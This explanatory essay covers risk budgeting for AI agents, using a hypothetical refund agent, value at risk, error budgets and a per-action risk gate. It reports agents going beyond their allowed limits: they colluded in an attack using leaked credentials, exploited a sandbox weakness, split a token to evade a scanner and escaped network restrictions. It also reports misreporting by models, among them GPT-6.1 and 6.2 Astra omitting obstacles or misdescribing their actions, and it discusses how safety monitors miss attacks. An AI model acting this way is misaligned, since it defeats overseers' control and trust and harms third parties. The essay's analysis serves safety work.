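Assuming that every deletion costs exactly $3 million is another simplification. Nagaraj and Lee suggest combining a Poisson count with a heavy-tailed severity, in which a few very large losses account for much of the total. Banks do this for rare operating losses such as fraud and system failures. If most deletions cost $1 million but a few cost $20 million, the average could still be $3 million, but the worst years would be much worse than those calculated here.

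When there are many classes and costs are uncertain, an organisation would normally simulate the year thousands of times and examine the spread of totals. The example in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* uses 1,000 simulated years. The average loss is $55,884, with one year in ten below $30,743 and one in ten above $87,879. The spread is narrow because the example includes no loss on the scale of a $3 million deletion.

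### Value at risk and the average of the worst years

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that a year's total will not exceed, at a stated level of confidence. A 95 per cent VaR of $3.13 million means that losses will be $3.13 million or less in at least 95 years out of 100. The 95 per cent *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of years.

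For the refund agent, holding the two commoner classes at $130,000, the figures are:

| Confidence level | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $130,000 | $3.13 million |
| 95% | $3.13 million | $4.25 million |
| 99% | $6.13 million | $6.49 million |

The 95 per cent CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of years. That group consists of the 1.75 per cent of years with two or more deletions and another 3.25 per cent with one deletion each. These years average about 1.37 deletions, which cost $4.12 million, and the more common classes add $130,000.

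Unexpected loss is VaR minus expected loss, so it is $2.4 million at 95 per cent confidence and $5.4 million at 99 per cent. The 99 per cent figures for VaR and unexpected loss both assume that the company keeps the agent running after a first deletion. If the company switched it off at once, a second deletion would be very unlikely, and the worst year would cost little more than $3.13 million.

At 80 per cent confidence, the VaR would be the same if the agent had no access to the database, or if a deletion cost $30 million. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) explains that, in general, VaR limits how often a bad outcome occurs but doesn't measure how bad it is. CVaR does depend on the cost of a deletion, so it is the safer figure for a company with rare, large losses.

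VaR can also mislead when an organisation adds it up across departments. Suppose the company runs a second, identical agent with its own database in another country, and the two agents fail independently. Each has an 80 per cent VaR of $130,000, which adds up to $260,000, but the 80 per cent VaR for the pair is $3.26 million because the chance of no deletions at either is only 67 per cent. Adding CVaRs never understates the combined risk. The two agents' CVaRs add up to $6.26 million, which is more than the pair's CVaR of about $4.3 million.

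Some versions of VaR leave out the worst years. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, for example, counts only losses between the 10th and 90th percentiles. For the refund agent, this would discard the worst tenth of years, which is more than half of the years with a deletion.

### When many failures share a cause

The calculations so far assume that failures are independent, but in the Hugging Face attack they clearly were not. On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR found that about 1,200 exchanged messages through a server that supplied software packages, and about 700 of these later took part in the attack.

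If each of the 1,200 agents had joined independently with a chance of 1 in 100, about 12 would have taken part, and 700 would have been practically impossible. But their decisions to join had several common causes. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in ExploitGym, and they looked for ways to cheat the scoring. They used the same server, and most of the activity came from a single research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. They also shared what they found. According to OpenAI, one agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them where the others could use them.

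The 700 agents were 58 per cent of those that used the message board, but at most a few per cent of those OpenAI launched. Neither figure is a rate for deployed agents, because OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. But when a company runs many copies of one model on shared systems, some of the same causes can affect many agents at once.

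Suppose that half of the refund agent's 2,000 wrong refunds a year are unrelated mistakes. The other half come from a faulty model update that occurs in one year out of 20 and causes 20,000 wrong refunds, about a week's work for the agent, before anyone notices. The long-run average is still 2,000 wrong refunds and $80,000 a year. But wrong refunds cost $40,000 in most years and $840,000 in a year with a faulty update, so last year's count is no longer a good guide, even for the most common class.

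Dividing the work among more agents does not help if they all receive the same update. Xu and colleagues show this for a group of insured customers, and the algebra is the same for agents within one company. If a shared event has probability q and raises the average loss by d, the variance of that average approaches q(1 − q)d², not zero, as the group grows. Here q is 0.05 and the update adds $800,000 to the company's total loss. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) of that total is therefore at least $174,000, however many agents share the work. If the agents made mistakes independently, it would be a few thousand dollars.

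A shared cause can raise the expected loss as well as the spread. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker may make a harmful action more likely, delay its discovery and widen the damage, all at once. Suppose that in nine years out of ten, the refund company expects 0.1 deletions at $2 million each. In the tenth year an attacker is active, and it expects 1.1 deletions at $12 million each. Averaged over the ten years, the frequency is 0.2 and the severity is $3 million, which multiply to the familiar $600,000. But the true expected loss is:

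0.9 × 0.1 × $2 million + 0.1 × 1.1 × $12 million = $1.5 million

The mistake is to average severity over years when most deletions happen in the bad year. Srivastava's formula requires an average over deletions, which is $7.5 million. At that severity, the agent's expected losses from deletions alone would equal everything it saves. Nagaraj and Lee find a similar gap in their simulation, where the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. An attacker is present in 3 per cent of all their simulated sessions but in 98 per cent of the costliest 1 per cent. Their parameters are illustrative, so the size of the gap could be quite different for a real agent.

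### Which errors move the total

The company knows its rate of wrong refunds fairly well, because it sees about 2,000 of them a year. Its deletion rate is closer to a guess. Unfortunately, the total depends mostly on the guess:

| Change to the estimate | Expected yearly loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | $730,000 | |
| Wrong refunds twice as common | $810,000 | +11% |
| Disclosures twice as common | $780,000 | +7% |
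| Deletions ten times rarer | $190,000 | −74% |
| Deletions ten times as common | $6.13 million | +740% |

A tenfold error is plausible, since the forecasts of rare behaviours by Jones and colleagues were often off by more than that. A much smaller error would also matter, because the agent's expected losses equal its savings at about one deletion in 2.2 million tasks, only 2.3 times the estimated rate. By the 3/n rule, a year without a deletion would show only that the rate is below 3 in a million. At 3 in a million, the company would lose $9 million a year to deletions.

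Counting wrong refunds more carefully would barely improve the estimate. The company could learn more by testing how severe a deletion would be, which it can do without waiting for one. It could restore a backup of the billing database to a spare machine, time the work and see which invoices are missing. If good backups cut the cost of a deletion to $300,000, the expected loss from deletions would fall to $60,000 a year, and a tenfold error in their rate would add $540,000 to the total instead of $5.4 million.

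## Deciding what rate to accept

If nothing changes, the refund agent will lose its company an expected $730,000 a year. The company can lower that figure with reviewers, tests and narrower permissions, but these cost money, and each extra dollar tends to prevent less loss than the one before. The standard economic rule is to spend on prevention until the next dollar avoids less than a dollar of expected loss, because preventing the remaining failures would cost more than fixing them.

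### Spending until the next dollar stops paying

The rule has its roots in accident law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American court considered a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. To judge whether the owner had been careless, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of keeping someone aboard with the expected harm from leaving the barge unattended. Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

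B < P × L

B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the harm. The right-hand side is the expected loss. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, within the limits of justice. If prevention has diminishing returns, that combined cost is lowest when the next dollar spent on prevention avoids exactly one dollar of harm.

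In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, the payments writer Patrick McKenzie applies the same reasoning to stolen credit cards. He compares a head of fraud who aims for zero fraud to a head of marketing who aims to spend nothing on marketing. Much of the burden of prevention falls on honest customers, and every extra field in a checkout form loses some sales. A business with margins above 90 per cent, such as a streaming service, will accept a lot of fraud to avoid losing those sales. A seller of game consoles has thinner margins, so it screens more orders.

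Checks on agents have a similar hidden cost. The refund agent saves $1.50 per task, so a check that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of its tasks costs the company $15,000 a year in lost savings. If the agent saved $30 per task, the same check would cost $300,000.

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running large online services, calculates what higher reliability is worth to a service with $1 million in revenue. Raising the share of requests that succeed from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent is worth $1 million × 0.0009, or $900, so Google would do it only if it cost less than that. Each step up in reliability can cost 100 times as much as the last.

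Suppose the company paid someone $1.50 to review each of the refund agent's 1,000,000 tasks. That would cost $1.5 million, which is about twice the expected loss and as much as the agent saves. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would prevent only 73 cents of loss per task.

Reviewing only the largest refunds could still save money. The agent gets 1 refund in 500 wrong, and the company fails to recover 40 per cent of the money it wrongly refunds, so each refund carries an expected loss of 0.08 per cent of its value. A $1.50 review that catches every error therefore saves more than it costs on refunds above $1,875, if the agent makes mistakes on large refunds as often as on small ones.

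Approving database operations is much better value. If the agent carries out 500 a year and an engineer approves each one for $50, the company spends $25,000. If this halves the number of deletions, it avoids $300,000 in losses. If deletions were ten times rarer than the company thinks, or if good backups made each one ten times cheaper, the approvals would avoid $30,000, still slightly more than they cost. If both were true, they would avoid only $3,000, and the company should drop them.

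The company could then add a second approver, and a third. In the table, each new approver is assumed to catch half of the deletions the others missed.

| Approvers | Expected yearly loss from deletions | Avoided by the last approver | Cost of the last approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600,000 | | |
| 1 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $25,000 |
| 2 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $25,000 |
| 3 | $75,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
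| 4 | $37,500 | $37,500 | $25,000 |
| 5 | $18,750 | $18,750 | $25,000 |

The company should stop at four approvers and accept a deletion rate of 1 in 80 million tasks. Five approvers would cost $125,000 and save $581,250 in total, but adding the fifth would cost $6,250 more than it saves. In practice the company should probably stop sooner, because people who read the same request tend to miss the same things, and each may check less carefully knowing that others will look.

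The calculation uses only expected loss, so it treats a 1 in 5 chance of losing $3 million as equal to a certain loss of $600,000. A company that could not survive a $3 million loss should spend more on prevention than expected loss alone would justify.

A company should also spend more if it cares about losses that fall on others. Hand and Calabresi counted harm to everyone, but a company following the rule for its own benefit counts only its own costs. Suppose each disclosure costs the company $5,000 and the customer $15,000. Ten disclosures a year do $200,000 of harm, but the company would refuse to pay $80,000 for a check that stopped them all, because it would save only $50,000. McKenzie sees a role for regulation where businesses can "spend other people's risk budgets" in this way.

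### Comparing with the realistic alternative

Many organisations do not know what a failure costs or how many failures a check would prevent. They can still compare the agent with whatever would do the work in its place.

Suppose the refund company's staff used to make twice as many wrong refunds and disclosures as the agent does. Their mistakes would have cost $260,000 a year, compared with $130,000 for the agent's. But the staff could not delete the billing database because they never had write access to it, while the agent's expected loss from deletions is $600,000. The agent makes fewer mistakes in the ordinary work but has the larger expected loss overall, so the company needs to compare each class of failure separately.

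A miss rate should also be judged against what people actually do. Auto mode's 17 per cent miss rate is poor compared with that of a person who carefully checks every action, but few users seem to do that. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

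Anthropic tested the comparison directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They approved or refused the agent's requests in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran in either case. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

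The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures give the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester working behind auto mode would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110. Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

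Given these results, the assumption that an approver halves deletions looks optimistic. If the refund company's engineers caught only 13.6 per cent of deletions, the approvals would avoid about $82,000 in losses a year. At 5 per cent they would avoid $30,000, which is still more than their $25,000 cost. The engineers would probably do better than the testers, because 500 approvals a year is only about two per working day. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. This suggests that people look harder at some kinds of request, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

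Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

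Anthropic has a commercial interest in both results, since auto mode lets customers run its agents for longer. The testers were also working on code that was not theirs, so a mistake would not harm them. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is so wide that developers could catch several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did and still catch fewer than auto mode.

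The flagged sessions are weaker evidence, because both percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions but 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. A model also graded the harm, and Tang and colleagues found their own model weak at that task.

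Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks to get past auto mode, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. Across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time even without permission checks, so almost all of the protection in that test came from the models, and auto mode could add very little.

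A new arrangement with a lower failure rate than the old one can still do more harm in total if people use it more. Users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to code). If the amount of work rises by 25 per cent, the harm per piece of work must fall by at least 20 per cent to keep total harm from rising.

### Setting a ceiling whatever the benefit

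Some failures are bad enough that an organisation's leaders will not accept them above a certain rate, however much money the agent makes. Regulators set such limits on risks to life, and companies can set them for other harms. In Google's example of an application that stores contacts, engineers can fix a problem that sometimes stops profile pictures from loading while the service keeps running. But if the application shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down until engineers have fixed the problem.

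Auto mode now has a ceiling of this sort for data leaks. Anthropic designed its checking model never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The ceiling still depends on the checking model detecting the leak, which it did not always do in Anthropic's earlier test.

A ceiling can require spending that the marginal rule would reject. Suppose the refund company's board will accept at most a 1 per cent chance a year of losing the billing database. The chance is about 1.2 per cent with four approvers and about 0.6 per cent with five, so the company must hire the fifth, at a net cost of $6,250 a year. If the approvers tend to miss the same things, even five may not be enough, and the company would probably have to remove the agent's write access. The board should see the cost of either option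 before it sets the ceiling, because it may be paying a lot for a small reduction in risk.

### A rate accepted and a rate refused

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic accepted a known miss rate because, on its evidence, ordinary manual approval was worse. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

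By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after internal tests, having planned to release it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

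GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes progress on "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing a task. An agent that pushes through obstacles finishes more work, but some of those obstacles are deliberate limits. Jain said finding the balance remains difficult.

OpenAI's decision looks like a fixed ceiling on the rate of undesired actions, since the new model's greater capability did not change the outcome. But it also fits a comparison with the realistic alternative, which was to keep selling GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Astra stayed within its limits more reliably than the new model. In OpenAI's own tests of browsing and office work, it was also significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions.

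A model's record depends on the test. In simulations by AISI, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain. A company that judged Astra on office work alone would have accepted it without learning this. OpenAI planned at first to give only a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had earlier paused training of its most capable systems after an agent got around network restrictions during training. By the release, it had resumed training them and cut off their internet access. According to the new model's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment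 tests, especially those involving agents' work, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what it had done.

Poor reporting was one of the two faults Jain gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, may well report more honestly than the shelved model did, but on this measure it is still worse than the model customers already had. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model improved enough to meet it or OpenAI lowered it.

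In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. His argument is strongest where the harm falls on people outside the company, who have no say in how much of it to accept. For mistaken refunds that only the company pays for, its leadership seems like the right group to set the limit.

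### Whether accepting a rate dulls the response

Once an organisation has accepted a failure rate, its staff may stop treating individual failures as warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI described problems with an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, but the instructions for the public project it was working on said to submit results to GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions, and spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox to do so. On another task, a scanner blocked the model for using a login token, so it split the token into two pieces that the scanner would not recognise.

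OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, added monitoring that could stop a session, and then restored access. Mowshowitz praises the pause and the candid report, but writes, "We have become numb to all this." He is most worried that OpenAI did not seem surprised. Its earlier models had also looked for a way to submit results to GitHub and had given up when they failed to find one. Mowshowitz thinks those attempts should have counted as a serious warning. He argues that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching individual failures without fixing the model's willingness to break its limits.

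Budgeting by residual rate can hide a rise in attempted undesired actions. Suppose an agent attempts ten times as many as last year, while a better monitor misses a tenth as large a share of them. The residual rate is unchanged and the agent is still within its budget, but the company now depends far more on the monitor. If the agent then learns to avoid the monitor, it could cause ten times as many failures as it would have if it had learned to do so the year before. An organisation can guard against this by tracking attempts as well as failures, and by investigating any new kind of attempt even when the monitor stopped it.

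Severity labels can also hide warnings. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations with the new safeguards, it judged everything the safeguards missed to be low-severity. According to Mowshowitz, one of those misses was a command to stop every running process the agent could reach, and a time limit happened to contain the damage. Grading that outcome as minor would be reasonable, but the same command on a live system could have done serious damage.

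The main reply to Mowshowitz is that organisations accept a failure rate whether or not they write it down. The Claude Code users who switched off permission checks had accepted one, probably without estimating it. Google observes that software teams usually settle into an informal balance between risk and effort, and can rarely show that it reflects more than the engineers' negotiating skills. Writing down the accepted rate lets people challenge it and makes it obvious when the actual rate is higher.

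The card industry's experience with fraud suggests that an organisation can accept a rate and stay alert. In *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes*, McKenzie writes that financial companies know the optimal amount of fraud is not zero, yet fraud will "eat you alive" unless they are at least minimally competent at dealing with it. But fraud appears in their accounts every quarter, which gives them a constant reason to pay attention. A failed sandbox escape costs nothing and appears in no accounts, so it is much easier to ignore.

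## Enforcing the budget while agents run

Suppose the refund company's leadership accepts 2,000 wrong refunds a year. A yearly count comes too late for the engineers who run the agent to prevent the damage. They need to count over a shorter period, get a warning early, and agree beforehand on how to respond. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, use an error budget for this.

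### Error budgets at Google

An error budget starts from a service level objective (SLO), which is the share of requests that a service should handle successfully. The budget is what remains:

error budget = 1 − SLO

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service that aims to handle 99.9 per cent of requests without error. If it receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. If errors in the past four weeks exceed the budget, the developers stop every release except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20 per cent of the budget requires a review and at least one top-priority fix, even if the budget has not run out.

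The budget settles a standing argument between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and reliability engineers, who see each release as a risk. At Google, the two sides agree on the budget, and an automatic monitoring system tracks how much of it has been used. Developers who have nearly used up their budget tend to ask for more testing themselves, since a freeze would delay their launch. This incentive depends on the reliability engineers having the authority to stop a launch. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze as a last resort and suggests alternatives, such as agreeing that developers will spend more time on reliability.

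The *burn rate* is how fast a service is using its budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out at the end of the period. At a burn rate of 10, a 30-day budget lasts three days.

The refund agent's budget of 2,000 wrong refunds a year is about 167 a month, or 38 a week. If the company counts 100 in the first week of a month, the burn rate is about 2.6. At that rate, the month's budget will run out on the twelfth day, and the month will end with about 435 wrong refunds.

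A burn rate slightly above 1 means much less, because the company already expects about 2,000 wrong refunds a year and chance alone would push the count above 167 in nearly half of all months. A budget of 200 a month would be more practical, because an unchanged agent would exceed it only about once in 15 years. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends alerting an engineer at once if a service uses 2 per cent of its monthly budget in an hour or 5 per cent in six hours. With a budget of 200, those thresholds are four wrong refunds in an hour or ten in six hours, compared with a normal rate of about one every four and a half hours.

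### What has to change for agents

Freezing releases works for ordinary software because changes cause roughly 70 per cent of outages, according to Thurgood's policy. An agent can issue a wrong refund even when nobody has changed it. A freeze might stop the error rate from rising further, but if customers have started asking for something the agent misunderstands, the errors will continue. The company's rule therefore has to limit the agent's work as well as its updates.

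Stopping the agent is rarely the right response to cheap failures. Stopping the refund agent would cost the company about $29,000 a week in lost savings, while 100 wrong refunds a week cost $4,000. Even if staff made no mistakes, stopping the agent would save money only if it issued more than about 720 wrong refunds a week. The company would do better to return to the previous version of the agent, or have staff approve its larger refunds until the rate of wrong refunds falls.

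One budget for all failures would also hide the serious ones. If a database deletion counted as one failure out of 200, it would use 0.5 per cent of the month's budget and not even require a review under Thurgood's 20 per cent rule. In money, it equals 75,000 wrong refunds, more than 37 years' allowance. Each severity class therefore needs its own budget and its own response:

| Class | Expected | Budget | Response when exceeded |
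|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 167 a month | 200 a month | Restore the previous version; staff approve larger refunds |
| Disclosure of another customer's records | 2.5 a quarter | 5 a quarter | Restrict the agent to one customer's records at a time |
| Deletion of the billing database | 0.2 a year | 0 | Withdraw database access after the first deletion |

A budget of zero means that the company will act after the first deletion, not that it expects none. *Agent Evals Need Incident Budgets, Not Just Accuracy*, a practitioner's article, similarly recommends four severity tiers. The budget is "effectively zero" for unauthorised actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders, and larger for wasted steps.

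Counting failures is harder for agents than for websites. A web server that fails usually returns an error code, but an agent that refunds the wrong customer reports success. *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a team that met its 99.9 per cent target every quarter while support tickets rose by 40 per cent. The team had counted a task as successful whenever the model returned a response.

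Reading a sample of the refund agent's work would find some of these failures, but it is expensive. A random sample of 1,000 refunds would contain about two wrong ones, too few to show whether the rate had doubled. A sample of 5,000 would contain about ten, which is enough, but reviewing them at $1.50 per refund would cost $7,500 a month, more than the roughly $6,700 a month the company loses to wrong refunds.

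Complaints take less work to count. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Detectr, a Google system that groups user complaints from support messages, forums and social media to find outages that the company's monitoring has missed. But a customer who receives money by mistake has little reason to complain, so complaints would mostly reveal refunds that the agent wrongly refused. The company could instead automatically compare each day's refunds with its record of returned goods and have staff read only the mismatches.

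### Who does this already

Accounts of named organisations running error budgets for their agents' undesired actions are hard to find. Most of what exists is advice from practitioners and vendors. *AI Agent Reliability Engineering in 2026*, another practitioner's article, calls the field less mature than it should be.

The closest documented case is Google's AI Operator, an agent that investigates faults in Google's services and proposes repairs. It has run on thousands of incidents. Before an agent acts, a separate control system assesses the risk, based partly on how much error budget the affected service has left. If the risk looks high, an engineer must approve an action that the agent could otherwise have taken alone. Engineers can also pause all agents' actions at once. Agents are given more independence for particular kinds of incident when their answers match those that human experts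 have verified. However, this error budget belongs to the service under repair, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not describe one for the agent's own mistakes.

Microsoft (2026) released an open-source toolkit for controlling agents in April, and recommends borrowing methods that already work in other areas of computing. The toolkit's *Agent SRE* package provides error budgets with alerts at chosen burn rates, and can cut off an agent when its budget runs out. The package's example target for following policy is 100 per cent, which leaves no budget for violations. The package is still a preview, and its "Trusted By" list names projects it works with but gives no results from organisations that have used its budgets.

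### Charging each action against a reserve

An error budget responds only after failures happen, so it can't prevent the first database deletion. Hao-Hsuan Chen's *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a gate that prices each risky action before it runs. Chen's companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), gives the theory.

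In Chen's design, the agent has no passwords or payment access of its own. It can only submit proposals, which the gate sorts into seven classes. Three of them run without a charge: reading data, adding new data, and payments below a set cap. Each of the other four has a *safe default*, a weaker action that records what the agent wanted to do:

| Proposed action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Change existing data, reversibly | Show the change without making it |
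| Destroy data | Log the proposal |
| Make a payment above the cap | Draft it for human approval |
| Commit the organisation to an outsider, such as by email | Pass it to a human |

The charge for an action is the extra risk of carrying it out instead of its safe default:

charge = ρ(loss if the action runs) − ρ(loss if the safe default runs)

Here ρ is a risk measure, a rule that turns a range of possible losses into one number. If the result is negative, the charge is zero. The safe default has to be fixed in advance, because an operator might otherwise pick a risky one afterwards to make the charge look small.

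Chen mainly uses the entropic risk measure, which gives extra weight to large losses:

ρ(L) = (1/γ) × log E[exp(γL)]

E is the average over possible outcomes, and a larger γ means more caution. Suppose a database change has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1,000 loss, and its safe default costs nothing. The expected loss is $10, but with γ set at 0.002 per dollar, the charge is about $31.

The gate cannot compute the exact charge, so it uses a cautious upper estimate. If the estimate fits within the remaining reserve, the gate subtracts it and the action runs. Otherwise the gate blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a human. The gate also checks that nothing relevant has changed since it made the estimate, and prevents two agents from using the same part of a shared reserve.

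Chen's refund tests include a simple pricing formula. If E is the total paid to one customer over a certain period, the total charge is 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below $50. With a reserve of 500 for one customer, the gate would treat three refunds as follows:

| Proposed refund | Customer's total | Charge | Reserve afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200 | 225 | 275 | Runs |
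| $150 | $350 | 225 | 50 | Runs |
| $100 | $450 | 150 | 50 | Drafted for human approval |

The gate does not return the 450 it has spent, even if both refunds turn out to be correct. An agent can therefore use up its reserve without losing any money, which will make more work for the people who approve its later actions.

Charging on the running total is meant to stop an agent from avoiding the gate by splitting a payment. In an earlier version of Chen's rules, a single $500 refund had a charge of 675 and the gate refused it, but ten $50 coupons each fell under the cap and went through without a charge. With the running total, the charge for the ten coupons is also 675. But if the gate checked them one at a time, seven would fit within a reserve of 500 and the customer would receive $350. In Chen's final version, the gate calculates the charge for the whole set before any coupon is issued,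 and refuses all ten. This works only where the gate keeps a single total, so someone with several accounts could still split a payment unless the gate links the accounts.

### What the guarantee promises

Chen's main theorem concerns the total charge for the actions that run. If the gate's estimates are all high enough with probability 1 − δ, then with at least that probability:

sum of true charges ≤ starting reserve

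The gate never spends more than the remaining reserve, so the estimated charges cannot add up to more than the starting amount. If no true charge exceeds its estimate, the total of the true charges cannot exceed the starting amount either.

This limits the total risk the agent takes on rather than the money it loses. *Insuring Every Action* adds a guarantee about actual losses. Each action's reserve must cover its loss with probability at least 1 − αₛ, and the αₛ for all actions must sum to at most α. The chance that total losses ever exceed the total reserved is then at most α.

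If α is 5 per cent and is divided equally over 100 actions, each reserve must cover its action's loss 99.95 per cent of the time. The database change with a 1 per cent chance of a $1,000 loss would therefore need a reserve of at least $1,000, although its charge is only $31.

Like value at risk, the guarantee can require almost no reserve for rarer losses. The refund agent performs 500 database operations a year, with 0.2 expected deletions, so each operation has a 0.04 per cent chance of causing a deletion. A reserve of zero would be enough for 99.96 per cent of operations and would meet the condition, even though the company could lose $3 million. Chen's charge grows with the size of the loss, so the actual reserve would be above zero, but the guarantee does not require it to be anywhere near $3 million.

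Both guarantees also depend on the estimates being high enough, which is hard to ensure. Standard methods for setting such limits from past data assume that future cases resemble past ones, and an agent that changes its behaviour after a refusal can break that assumption. Chen does not directly test whether the reserves cover losses as often as the guarantee requires, and leaves that to later work.

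### How the gate performed

Chen tested the gate in four settings, partly by recording what agents proposed and replaying the proposals with different reserves. The database test used 360 such recordings from three models. With a reserve of 5,250 units, no action that carried a charge ran, and there were no losses. At 6,500, the agents destroyed data in 53 per cent of runs, and the average loss was $947, compared with about $1,075 without a gate. In this setting, the reserve prevented the worst losses only while it was too small to cover the charge for deleting a table, and a simple ban on deletion would also have prevented them.

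The simulated refund desk gives a better reason for pricing actions. A fixed limit on individual actions allowed 75 per cent of the agent's authority (its side-effect actions, weighted by importance), with an average loss of $287. A reserve of 700 allowed 77 per cent, with an average loss of $147. The simulation also penalised wrongly refusing customers, so the gate could not do well just by blocking everything. But the simulation used only five constructed scenarios, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to a real refund desk.

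Chen also let the three models work on a live database with a reserve of 500. None caused a loss in 30 runs (one of which had a technical failure), whereas the same tasks without a gate led to losses of $1,350 or $700. This shows that the gate worked, but it is only weak evidence that its prices were right, because deleting a table required more than 6,000 units. When Chen raised the reserve to 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs and the third did so in two of five.

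With the low reserve, the models averaged between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals that carried a charge after the first refusal. When Chen sent refused deletions to humans, runs averaged between 1.8 and 3.0 requests each. Many agents retrying in this way could quickly tire their approvers.

### Where these rules break

An error budget gives little warning about rare failures. In Google's example of a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9 per cent target, a single failure uses 13.9 per cent of the monthly budget. Google notes that an alert triggered by that failure comes too late if each failure is serious. The problem is milder for the refund agent's disclosures. If their rate doubled from 2.5 to 5 a quarter, the count would still stay within the budget of five in about six quarters out of ten. For deletions, the company will probably get no warning before the first $3 million loss.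 Google suggests artificial traffic for services with little traffic, and the company could give the agent test tasks on a copy of the database. That would provide more data, but only about the situations that the testers thought to include.

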